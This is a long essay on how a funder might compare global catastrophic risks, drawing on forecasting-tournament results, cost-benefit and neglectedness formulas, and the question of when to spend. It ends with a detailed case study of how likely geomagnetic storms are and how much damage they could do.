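By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate on these. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were also too optimistic about some climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

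The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Funders therefore have good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's estimate, but they still have no good way to decide which group to believe.

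The superforecasters' errors on AI count somewhat against their low estimates, because they were sceptical partly about how fast AI would advance. But they could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that AI would struggle to kill a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a separate panel of AI experts gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

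Conditional forecasts like these are more useful to a funder than a single overall estimate, because the funder can update them as the conditions come true. The Forecasting Research Institute collected similar forecasts for biology. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models acquired certain capabilities.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to governments, rejects the use of such numbers. The essay is right that nobody should make a decision that depends on whether the risk is 2 per cent or 4. But a funder who ignores the forecasts still has to choose, and will rely on unstated guesses instead. It is better to use the forecasts to check whether the same choice makes sense under each of the conflicting estimates. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000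 among the risks, both groups in the XPT gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as one caused by AI. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded.

The tournament is less useful for the rest of the funder's shortlist. It covered only three human-caused risks (AI, nuclear weapons and biology), so it produced no comparable figure for solar geoengineering.

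### Counting people who do not yet exist

Importance also depends on severity. Suppose one risk has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and another has a 10 per cent chance of killing ten million people. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8 million and 1 million, so the extinction risk is eight times as bad on that measure alone. If the chance of extinction is only 0.01 per cent, the order reverses, with 800,000 expected deaths against 1 million.

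If we also count future people, and humanity would otherwise go on to have another 100 billion members, extinction would mean losing 108 billion lives. A 0.01 per cent chance of it would then mean an expected loss of 10.8 million lives, which reverses the ranking of the two risks again. Only 2 billion future people are needed to make the risks equal, and most guesses about how many there will be are far higher.

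Whether to count the lives of people not yet born is a moral question that forecasts cannot settle. In 2014, Open Philanthropy discussed the idea, popular among effective altruists, that most of the people a donor can help have not been born yet. But many people do not think it is a great moral loss if someone never comes to exist. Anyone who gives full weight to future people may find that the risk of extinction outweighs every other concern.

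### Why lesser disasters might still matter

The example assumed that ten million deaths would not affect the future. Beckstead thought this was a poor assumption for disasters that kill hundreds of millions. He compared humanity after such a disaster to a sapling that has lost 40 per cent of its branches. Someone who knows little about trees could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood.

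He suggested some specific ways the damage could last. Innovative science happens in fairly few places and depends on skills that scientists pass on in person. A disaster in those places might stall research for decades, leaving humanity exposed to the next catastrophe or short of fossil fuels before it had found a replacement. It might also shift power to authoritarian states, which could then develop dangerous technology with less care.

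How much this matters depends on whether progress would restart by itself. Beckstead put the question to historians. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were inevitable once a species could pass on enough knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought that modern technology had needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that other countries would never have developed it without that culture. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe could permanently destroy the scientific culture that progress depends on.

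A disaster could also frighten people into preparing for a worse one. Beckstead replied that such lessons tend to be narrow, since the 1918 influenza did little to make people prepare for nuclear weapons. Covid-19 gives his reply some support. Many people in biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, followed by neglect, but Ord judged that Britain spent disappointingly little even at the start and that the United States did worse.

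The argument applies to solar geoengineering as well as geomagnetic storms, because Beckstead thought geoengineering was much more likely to disrupt the world than to wipe out humanity.

### Why the future may be worth less than it seems

The future is astronomically valuable only if humanity is likely to last a very long time. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that people who think the risk of extinction is high should therefore expect a shorter future, which leaves less to protect.

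Suppose, as a simple model, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, worth *v*/*r*. A funder who removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk lowers it by *f* × *r*, so the benefit is (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*. Because *r* cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation, whether the risk started at 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent.

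Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for a grant even more if the grant removes a fixed amount of risk. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent per century, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. Beckstead expected the background risk of extinction to fall once humanity could settle space or had built advanced AI. If so, getting through the next century or two could secure an enormous future. Thorstad was sceptical of this "time of perils" view, and a funder who relies on it has to defend a prediction about centuries nobody can observe. Even without it, half a century of life for all of humanity is a very large benefit. Thorstad's argument is therefore a much better reason to stop astronomical numbers from deciding everything than to ignore the risks.

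### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley set future generations aside and asked what the US government should spend if it cared only about ordinary costs and benefits.

They counted catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and used Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

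They then estimated that a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judged that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discounting steeply for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion. About 80 per cent of it would go to Americans already alive.

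The estimate of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on the two authors' judgement. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, which is only a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's figures are right. If the true risk is a tenth of what Ord's figures imply, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. A risk that low is a serious possibility, at least for AI, because the XPT forecasters disagreed so widely.

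A government also has to persuade voters, and Shulman and Thornley argued that voters would reject the sacrifices required by a policy based on the interests of future generations. A foundation can give those generations more weight, but it doesn't have to in order to take these risks seriously.

The case for the pandemic measures is the strongest because it doesn't rely on estimates of unprecedented disasters. A pandemic as bad as covid-19 happens roughly once a century, and covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

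## Estimating what extra money can do and how soon it is needed

The weakest number in Shulman and Thornley's calculation was their guess at how much a $400 billion package would lower the risk. A funder with $10 million to give has the same problem, because nobody can measure how much one grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The usual solution is to estimate three things that are easier to judge and multiply them.

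### The formula

The careers-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each of the three criteria as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When a funder multiplies the three ratios, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The third ratio, the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar, is one divided by the field's present budget. An extra $1 million is a 2 per cent increase in a field with $50 million a year and a 0.02 per cent increase in a field with $5 billion.

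The formula is true by definition, so it helps only if its parts are easier to estimate than the whole, which they often are. A funder can look up budgets and ask specialists what they would do with twice the money, but hardly anyone has a useful opinion about how much good a dollar does in biosecurity.

80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the original criteria, and developed the numerical version with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, derived nearly the same formula in a different way. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) estimates the value of an extra dollar of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. That value is *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, *z* is the money spent so far and *k* measures tractability. Cotton-Barratt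 had not set out to reproduce the three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

### Comparing a large risk with a small one

Suppose one risk has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century and receives $1 billion a year. Another, equally severe, has a 0.1 per cent chance and receives $10 million a year. Suppose also that doubling either budget would remove 1 per cent of the corresponding risk.

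Doubling the larger budget costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Doubling the smaller one costs $10 million and lowers it by 0.001 points. Either way, $1 million buys a reduction of 0.0001 points. The larger risk is a hundred times as likely but already receives a hundred times as much funding. The table changes one fact at a time about the smaller risk.

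| Change to the smaller risk | Reduction per $1 million (percentage points) | Value compared with the larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | Equal |
| It already receives $20 million a year | 0.00005 | Half |
| A doubling removes 5% of it instead of 1% | 0.0005 | Five times |
| Its likelihood is 1% instead of 0.1% | 0.001 | Ten times |

The answer is proportional to each input, so the least certain input matters most. For these risks, that is usually the likelihood. A funder might misjudge a budget by a factor of two or three, but the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold on the probability that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity. 80,000 Hours considers two causes a close call if they differ by less than about thirtyfold, and every row of the table is a close call by that standard.

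The two risks are also equally good targets only for a small grant. A $10 million grant would double the smaller field's funding, and its last dollars would do about half as much good as its first. The same grant would increase the larger field's funding by 1 per cent, too little to use up the best opportunities. If every doubling of a field's funding lowers its risk by the same amount, the grant lowers the larger risk by about 0.0014 points and the smaller by 0.001. This difference would have mattered in a field as small as solar geoengineering, for which Berger could find only about $10 million a year in funding worldwide.

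### Why each doubling might be worth the same

If every doubling of a field's spending removes the same share of the problem, going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion. Economists call such returns logarithmic.

One argument for this pattern comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier piece in Cotton-Barratt's series. It assumes that a problem is solved once total spending passes some threshold that nobody knows in advance. A vaccine might need another $10 million or another $10 billion. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of total spending has the same chance of reaching it. Suppose someone sees a 50 per cent chance of success before total spending reaches a thousand times today's level. That is about ten doublings, so each adds about 5 percentage points. For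 a more hopeful person, who sees a two-thirds chance within a hundred times today's level, each doubling adds about 10 points.

Those views of how hard the problem is differ greatly, but the answers differ only by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two criteria. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that nobody can solve soon, like sending people to other stars.

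He tried the method on nuclear fusion, using rough figures of $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time spending had grown a hundredfold. The return is (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ ln 100), or about $22 for every dollar. The calculation assumes somebody would probably solve fusion anyway, and extra money brings the solution forward. A solution to a catastrophe is worth nothing if it comes too late, so a funder also has to consider when it will be needed.

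In an essay on the theory of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a field has about as many problems costing around $1 million as problems costing around $10 million or $100 million, and that expensive problems are no more valuable to solve than cheap ones. Under these assumptions, researchers who start with the cheapest problems have to spend ten times as much for each new batch of benefits as for the last. Drug research provides some evidence that real fields behave this way. Cotton-Barratt noted that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line, while spending on drug research has grown exponentially.

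The logarithmic pattern is least reliable in very young fields, which are the ones that attract this kind of funder. Cotton-Barratt cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields. Their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress in a new field follows a square root, a hundredfold increase in spending makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable, rather than a hundredth as the logarithmic rule predicts. A funder who applies the logarithmic rule to such a field will overestimate the advantage of funding it early.

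### Where the pattern fails

Fixed costs are one exception. The Global Priorities Project, a group Cotton-Barratt also worked with, gave the example of a job that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part costing 1,000 units. Nobody can finish the job for less than 1,000, however easy the unknown part is. Similarly, a funder cannot buy a satellite with a tenth of its price. A funder facing such a cost should either be able to pay all of it or know who will pay the rest.

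Some fields have too few people to use more money. Coefficient Giving's staff reported in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that nobody had sent a good application to fill some critical gaps. Finding people to fill those gaps took far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. Doubling such a field's budget in a year may achieve very little, even if doubling it over five years, with time to train people, would achieve a lot. The longer period is the fairer test of what extra money can do, because good projects often appear only after a funder commits to a field.

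Extra work can also do harm, so tractability may be negative. Berger took this possibility seriously for solar geoengineering because research on it might weaken support for cutting emissions. He thought this relatively unlikely, but even a small chance of harm can cancel much of the expected benefit. Suppose doubling the size of a field has a 90 per cent chance of removing 2 per cent of a risk and a 10 per cent chance of adding 10 per cent to it. The expected reduction is 1.8 − 1.0, or 0.8 per cent, which is less than half of the estimate that ignores the possible harm.

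### Counting the money already there

The formula uses a figure for present spending, which can vary a thousandfold depending on what is counted. If foundations were spending $5 million on biosecurity when the US government was spending $5 billion, a new $10 million grant would have equalled 0.2 per cent of their combined spending but 200 per cent of philanthropic spending.

A funder can get the right answer with either count, provided it uses the same one to judge tractability. If foundation money and government money pay for the same work, doubling the $5 million removes only about a thousandth as much risk as doubling all spending, so the thousandfold difference cancels out. A funder makes a mistake if it counts only philanthropy when judging neglectedness but imagines doubling the whole field's spending when judging tractability.

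The distinction matters if foundations can pay for things that governments won't. A funder who relies on this argument should be able to name those things, such as research that criticises a government's own programme.

Spending labelled as work on a problem can understate or overstate the resources that help with it. Little money goes to research described as anti-ageing, but 80,000 Hours believes that most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. It therefore counts only deliberate work on a problem and lowers its tractability estimate where other people are already making most of the progress. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) instead weighted resources by their relevance. If a tenth of the $5 billion for biosecurity helped against pandemics severe enough to be global catastrophes, the relevant total would be $500 million,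 and a $10 million grant would add 2 per cent to it.

Weighting by relevance is closer to what a funder wants to know, but someone has to choose the weights. Counting by label is easier to check but can still mislead. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders and their giving, warns that some money may appear twice because one listed funder gives to another, which passes it on. A count can also come out as zero, which would make the estimated value of the first dollar infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

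A grant may also change how other funders spend their money. Suppose a $1 million grant for policy research has a 5 per cent chance of redirecting $100 million of public money. On average it redirects $5 million, but this is a fivefold return only if that money would otherwise have done no good. If it was already doing 80 per cent as much good where it was, the gain is worth $1 million and the grant breaks even.

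Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a grant can also attract other funders by showing that a field is worthwhile, or put them off by taking the best opportunities. Because he lacked data, his calculations assume neither effect.

### Objections to the three criteria

A common complaint is that neglectedness gets counted twice. People call a field tractable because it still has easy things to do, which is true largely because few people work in it, and then give it further credit for being neglected. The definitions above avoid this because tractability measures the effect of a given proportional increase in resources, whatever the size of the field. 80,000 Hours adopted that definition in early 2017, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It had previously scored tractability qualitatively, and anyone who still scores it by feel can easily count neglectedness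 twice.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises the harder problem that, of two causes that look equally important and tractable to a funder, one may have less money because other funders know something discouraging about it. Their absence is weak evidence that work on extinction risks is futile if they care much less about future generations, but much stronger evidence if they share the funder's aims and have looked closely. In that case, the funder should ask them why they stayed away.

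The answer also depends on how broadly a cause is defined. 80,000 Hours admits that narrow causes tend to do better, so that malaria looks more pressing than global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. But cutting a cause into ten identical parts leaves the value of an extra dollar unchanged, because each part has a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the spending. A narrower definition can reveal a real difference in value when the parts are not identical. If one part of biosecurity held half the danger and received a tenth of the money, a dollar there would be worth five times the average for the field, assuming equal tractability. The estimate is misleading if it compares the harm from a whole cause with the spending on a small part of it.

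Some critics would drop the criteria whenever a funder can estimate a grant's effect directly. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives an example from global health. A team wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The funder's staff estimated the chances that regulators would validate the scanner, use it and get lead out of the market, and multiplied them to get an expected reduction of 0.16 per cent in the harm lead does worldwide. They did not need to know how much the world already spends on reducing that harm. The expected benefit was about 23,000 years of healthy life, or $15 per year, and the funder will usually pay up to about $50.

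The funder also uses its $50 limit to compare causes. If one field has more good grants than money to fund them, and good grants are hard to find in another, the funder can move money to the first until the last dollar does about equal good in both.

Direct estimates are better where the data allow them. 80,000 Hours agrees, but says they are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody yet knows what works. Most work on global catastrophic risks falls into these categories. Trevor Levin, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, suggested in *tlevin's quick takes* that neglectedness might be useful for scanning a very long list of causes, but that people should otherwise look directly at a cause's importance and current tractability. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had only a handful of risks left to compare, so by his standard it should have been asking what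 specific grants would do.

### When the danger falls and when the chance to act closes

The formula leaves out timing, but a dollar may do far more good in one year than in another, depending partly on when the danger comes. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that asteroid risk is spread roughly evenly over time. When a risk is steady, delay loses only the protection missed in the meantime. If a measure would cut a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent by a tenth, waiting five years gives up 0.05 percentage points of protection, and the measure works just as well afterwards.

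If a technology does not exist yet and won't be dangerous for twenty years, waiting five years to work on its risks does no direct harm, as long as the necessary work takes less than fifteen. But some work can't be hurried. In a 2014 essay on the timing of such work, Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. It may therefore be too late to influence a technology years before it becomes dangerous.

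A funder has less reason to hurry when a risk is steady, but saving the money is still hard to justify while a field is small. Cotton-Barratt compared a sole funder who spends a dollar on research today with one who saves it for a year. Spending it gives a benefit of *kB*/*z*, and saving it earns interest. With interest at 3 per cent and about a 5 per cent chance of success per doubling, saving is better only once total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. On the figures Shulman and Thornley used, preventing pandemics like covid-19 would be worth about $160 billion a year to the United States, so spending would be better until the total passed $300 billion.

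### How fast other funders arrive

Few funders stay alone in a field for long, which was one reason Karnofsky gave for starting soon. Suppose a field spends $50 million a year and a funder has $10 million. Giving the money now would add 20 per cent to the field's spending for a year. The funder could instead invest it for five years at 5 per cent interest and have about $12.8 million, but if the field had grown to $250 million a year by then, the grant would add only about 5 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, the early grant does 3.7 times as much good. The funder's investments would have to grow as fast as the field, at 38 per cent a year, to make up for the delay.

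Fields can grow faster than that. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety were on course in 2026 to reach about six times their 2024 level, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The example favours early giving more than it should because it compares each grant with a single year's budget. Suppose instead that what matters is the total work finished by a deadline at the end of the five years. The field would spend about $620 million by then. The $10 million given now would add 1.6 per cent to that total, while the $12.8 million given just before the deadline would add 2.1 per cent, so waiting would be slightly better.

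The case for giving early depends on how much an early grant increases the work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt modelled two extremes. In one model, a grant has no effect on how much other people do later. In the other, a field that is 20 per cent larger today stays 20 per cent larger as it grows, because its first researchers train students and attract funders. He expected the truth to lie in between. A grant to start a research group is closer to the second model, and a grant to buy equipment is closer to the first.

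He used the two models to compare safety work for human-level AI that arrives within twenty years with work for human-level AI that arrives in the five decades after that. A few colleagues at the institute supplied estimates, and their median estimate was that early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. They also thought that the later problem would receive about ten times as much total work, because there would be more time for it, and that present work on the early problem would be 1.5 times as well targeted. If grants do not affect later work, extra effort on the early problem is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about three times as much as effort on the later one. If growth is all that matters, effort on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much.

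The guesses behind these results varied too much for the results to be conclusive. Estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times, and the lowest would reverse the first result. But the argument behind the model doesn't depend on exact figures, and it applies to other risks too. If a catastrophe comes early, few people will have worked on preventing it, so each person's work will have made more difference. A funder should therefore give early dangers somewhat more weight than their likelihood alone justifies.

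### The value of waiting to learn

A funder who waits may learn what is worth funding. Ord compared people to the nearsighted because they cannot see distant threats clearly. Someone who spends a decade on such a threat may find that it was the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have had later.

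Suppose the funder with $10 million must choose between two approaches, only one of which works, and will learn which in five years. Waiting doubles the expected value of the grant. Giving now is still better if it is 3.7 times as good for other reasons, but waiting is clearly better if the funder only has to meet a fixed deadline. With ten approaches instead of two, waiting is better in both cases.

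All this assumes that the answer will arrive while the funder waits. Usually somebody has to fund the work that provides it, and even then the results may be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) analyses a person who cannot tell whether a failure means that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. A funder whose first three grants fail is in much the same position. It may be reasonable either to abandon the field or to try a fourth approach, and another year without grants won't show which is right.

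In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He did not expect this uncertainty to clear up before the transformation itself, so a government that waits for certainty will have only the crudest responses left. He recommended that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival, but warned that people who already work on AI risk might be betting too heavily on one.

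A long project can still be worth starting. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years was about 1 in 5. A book begun now would therefore have about a 4 in 5 chance of having its effect before transformative AI arrives. Ord had once thought there was no time left to write another book, but he came to believe he had given that argument too much weight.

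In the 2014 essay, Ord recommended recruiting people and building up money and reputation early, because these can serve whatever purpose later turns out to matter most. He would leave most specific research until the danger was closer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. But he allowed for some early research, because a field with nothing concrete to show will struggle to attract people, and because the danger might come sooner than expected.

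## Assessing geomagnetic storms

According to Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms*, Open Philanthropy's staff looked into geomagnetic storms because they thought the damage to power grids might be serious and fairly easy to quantify and reduce. Their shallow investigation, finished in May 2014, relied mainly on government risk assessments and a conversation with John Kappenman, a consultant whose damage estimates were far more alarming than most. The staff guessed that he overstated the risk. Late that year, they commissioned a deeper study from David Roodman, a consultant who soon joined the staff.

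### How a solar eruption reaches a transformer

A storm begins with a coronal mass ejection, an explosion that throws millions or billions of tonnes of magnetised gas off the sun. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, described the steps between that explosion and a damaged grid:

1. The gas hits the Earth. The fastest ejections travel at about 1 per cent of the speed of light and arrive in less than a day.
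2. The gas carries its own magnetic field, which disturbs the Earth's field most if it points south. In 1972 an ejection made the journey in a record 14.6 hours but did little harm, because its field pointed north.
3. For hours or days the Earth's field bends and ripples, and strong electric currents flow high in the atmosphere.
4. At ground level, the changing field induces a voltage. The faster the field changes, the higher the voltage.
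5. The voltage drives a current along the easiest path. Igneous rock conducts electricity poorly, so above it much of the current takes long power lines instead. It enters and leaves them through the transformers that connect the lines to the ground at each end.

The strength of the electric field a storm induces depends heavily on the local rock. Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Mapping a Carrington storm* that a repeat of the 1859 storm would induce about 30 volts per kilometre in one part of Virginia and 0.05 in another.

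A transformer uses two coils of wire around a steel core to change the voltage of electricity. Ordinary grid current reverses many times a second, so the magnetism in the core alternates and induces a current in the second coil. A geomagnetically induced current changes so slowly that it in effect magnetizes the core steadily in one direction. If the current is strong enough, the core reaches its magnetic limit during half of every cycle. The magnetic field then leaks into the surrounding metal and wires and heats them. The transformer also distorts the current on the grid and draws more of the reactive power that operators need to maintain the voltage.

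### Blackouts with and without lasting damage

The distortion appears almost at once, but the heating takes minutes or hours. Ramsis Girgis and Kiran Vedante, two engineers at the manufacturer ABB, argue that this delay protects the grid because safety equipment reacts to the distortion and disconnects a transformer before it overheats. If many transformers disconnect together, a large region may lose power within seconds, but operators can switch the grid back on after the storm.

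This is roughly what happened in Québec in March 1989. The grid collapsed in little more than a minute and about 6 million people lost power. Nine hours later, the utility had restored 83 per cent of the supply.

If a geomagnetic storm burns out large transformers, the power may stay off until they are replaced. These transformers are custom-made, and utilities keep few spares. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that a replacement took 5 to 16 months to obtain, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026). If hundreds failed together, the wait for replacements could last years. Hospitals, sewage works, food distribution and the cooling systems for spent nuclear fuel would be in trouble long before then.

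A nine-hour blackout is expensive, but it isn't a global catastrophe even if it covers a continent. How much the risk matters therefore depends mostly on how many transformers a storm would destroy.

### The claim that a storm could be ten times worse

In Kappenman's scenario for a once-a-century storm, 365 of the 2,146 high-voltage transformers in the United States were at risk of permanent damage. The affected regions were home to 130 million people, and the losses ran to trillions of dollars. Kappenman assumed magnetic changes about ten times as fast as those that brought down the Québec grid.

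Roodman first checked this against history. Scientists often rate storms by the Dst index, which tracks how far the Earth's magnetic field weakens, in nanotesla (nT), at four low-latitude observatories. A more negative number means a stronger storm. The 1989 storm reached −589 nT, the record since measurements began in 1957. The 1859 storm, known as the Carrington event after the astronomer who linked it to a solar flare, probably reached about −850 nT, which would make it 1.4 times as strong as the 1989 storm.

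In July 2012 an ejection about as fast as the one in 1859 crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the planet. It would have hit if it had left the sun a couple of weeks earlier or later. Researchers used measurements from a spacecraft in its path to estimate that it would have caused a storm of between −480 and −1,182 nT, the second of which is twice the modern record.

However, the Dst index is a global average, and Kappenman was right that a power line responds to how fast the magnetic field changes nearby. His factor of ten came from comparing a rate of about 4,800 nT per minute in Sweden in 1921 with 479 nT per minute in Québec in 1989.

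Kappenman calculated the Swedish figure from a reported voltage of 20 volts per kilometre on a telegraph line. Roodman traced that voltage back through a conference paper, a 1961 article and an encyclopaedia to a 1925 book by David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer. During the storm, some of Stenquist's copper wires had melted, which took a current of more than 2.5 amps. The wires had a resistance of 2.5 ohms per kilometre, so the voltage must have exceeded about 6.3 volts per kilometre. His iron wires, with a resistance of 8 ohms per kilometre, had survived, so he concluded that the voltage had not reached 20 and settled on about 10. Later writers mistook this upper limit of 20 for a measurement. Kappenman quoted his own source correctly, but by Kappenman's rule of thumb, Stenquist's estimate of 10 volts per kilometre implies only about 2,500 nT per minute.

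The comparison was also flawed because the Swedish figure was a peak at one place, while 479 represented a whole region. Single observatories had recorded much higher peaks in recent storms, including 1,994 nT per minute in Denmark in 1989 and 2,688 in Sweden in 1982. If we compare local peaks, the 1921 storm was no worse than the one in 1982, and the factor of ten falls to about one.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed Kappenman's work in 2011. It was not convinced that his worst case was plausible, and objected that the analysis relied on proprietary algorithms that outsiders could not check. But it said that severe damage was possible and that nobody had done a rigorous risk assessment.

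Roodman's check shows funders that an influential estimate can be tested cheaply. The estimate of trillions of dollars in damage depended partly on which of one man's wires had melted, and Roodman found this out by reading patiently. He showed that the worst storms are probably no more than twice as strong as those of recent decades, but not that a grid could withstand a storm of that strength.

### How often a storm like 1859's should come

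The best-known estimate was also alarming. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another storm as strong as 1859's at 12 per cent per decade. Riley assumed that the strength of storms follows a power law, a curve on which extreme events stay fairly common. On one such curve, half as many storms exceed 400 nT as exceed 200 nT, and a quarter as many exceed 800 nT.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, does not require that assumption. It allows several shapes for the tail of the curve, and the analyst chooses the one that best fits the data. The options include a tail in which storms become rarer much faster as their strength increases, and one with a maximum possible strength.

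Open Philanthropy published Roodman's comparison of the two methods. He took the hourly Dst readings from 1957 to 2014 and counted every reading beyond 100 nT as part of a storm, merging those within 48 hours of each other. This gave him 373 storms. Under the power law, 0.3 per cent of storms would be as strong as 1859's. Under the curve from extreme value theory, only 0.005 per cent would. He converted these shares to a chance per decade with the formula

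chance per decade = 1 − (1 − *x*)^(*N*/*T*)

where *x* is the share of storms that strong, *N* is the number of storms (373) and *T* is the number of decades (5.77). The power law gives 17.6 per cent per decade, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9.4 to 31.8 per cent. Extreme value theory gives 0.33 per cent, with an interval of 0 to 4.0 per cent. The same 373 storms therefore produce two answers that differ by a factor of more than fifty.

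Roodman preferred the lower estimate because its curve fitted the strongest storms better, though he admitted that 0.33 per cent looked a bit low. That figure implies less than a 7 per cent chance of even one such storm since the industrial revolution. A commenter on his post pointed to a third method, a Bayesian fit, which gives an answer between the two. It averages over all the curves that the data allow instead of relying on the best one. The average is higher than the best curve's estimate because a few fat-tailed curves raise it much more than the thin-tailed ones lower it.

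That reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015. The Dst record begins in 1957, so it omits the largest known storms. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) ranks the 1872 storm with those of 1859 and 1921 as the three strongest on record, all roughly the same size. If the true rate were 0.33 per cent per decade, Roodman's central estimate, the chance of at least two more storms like 1859's since then would be about 1 in 700. At 4 per cent, the top of his interval, it would be about 15 per cent. His upper limit is therefore much more plausible than his central estimate.

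Other researchers have also reached higher figures. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*, tried a different curve on nearly the same data and found that it fit better than the power law. *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* uses a cruder index with a much longer record. Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026), in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, gave a range from the published research. The table converts the first two results to a chance per decade.

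| Source | Data | Chance per decade of a storm like 1859's |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, power law | 1957–2014 | 17.6% (9.4–31.8%) |
| Roodman, extreme value theory | 1957–2014 | 0.33% (0–4.0%) |
| Love and colleagues | 1957–2012 | About 11% (4–21%) |
| *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* | 14 solar cycles | About 6%, for a slightly weaker storm |
| Hapgood and colleagues | Published studies | 3–12% |

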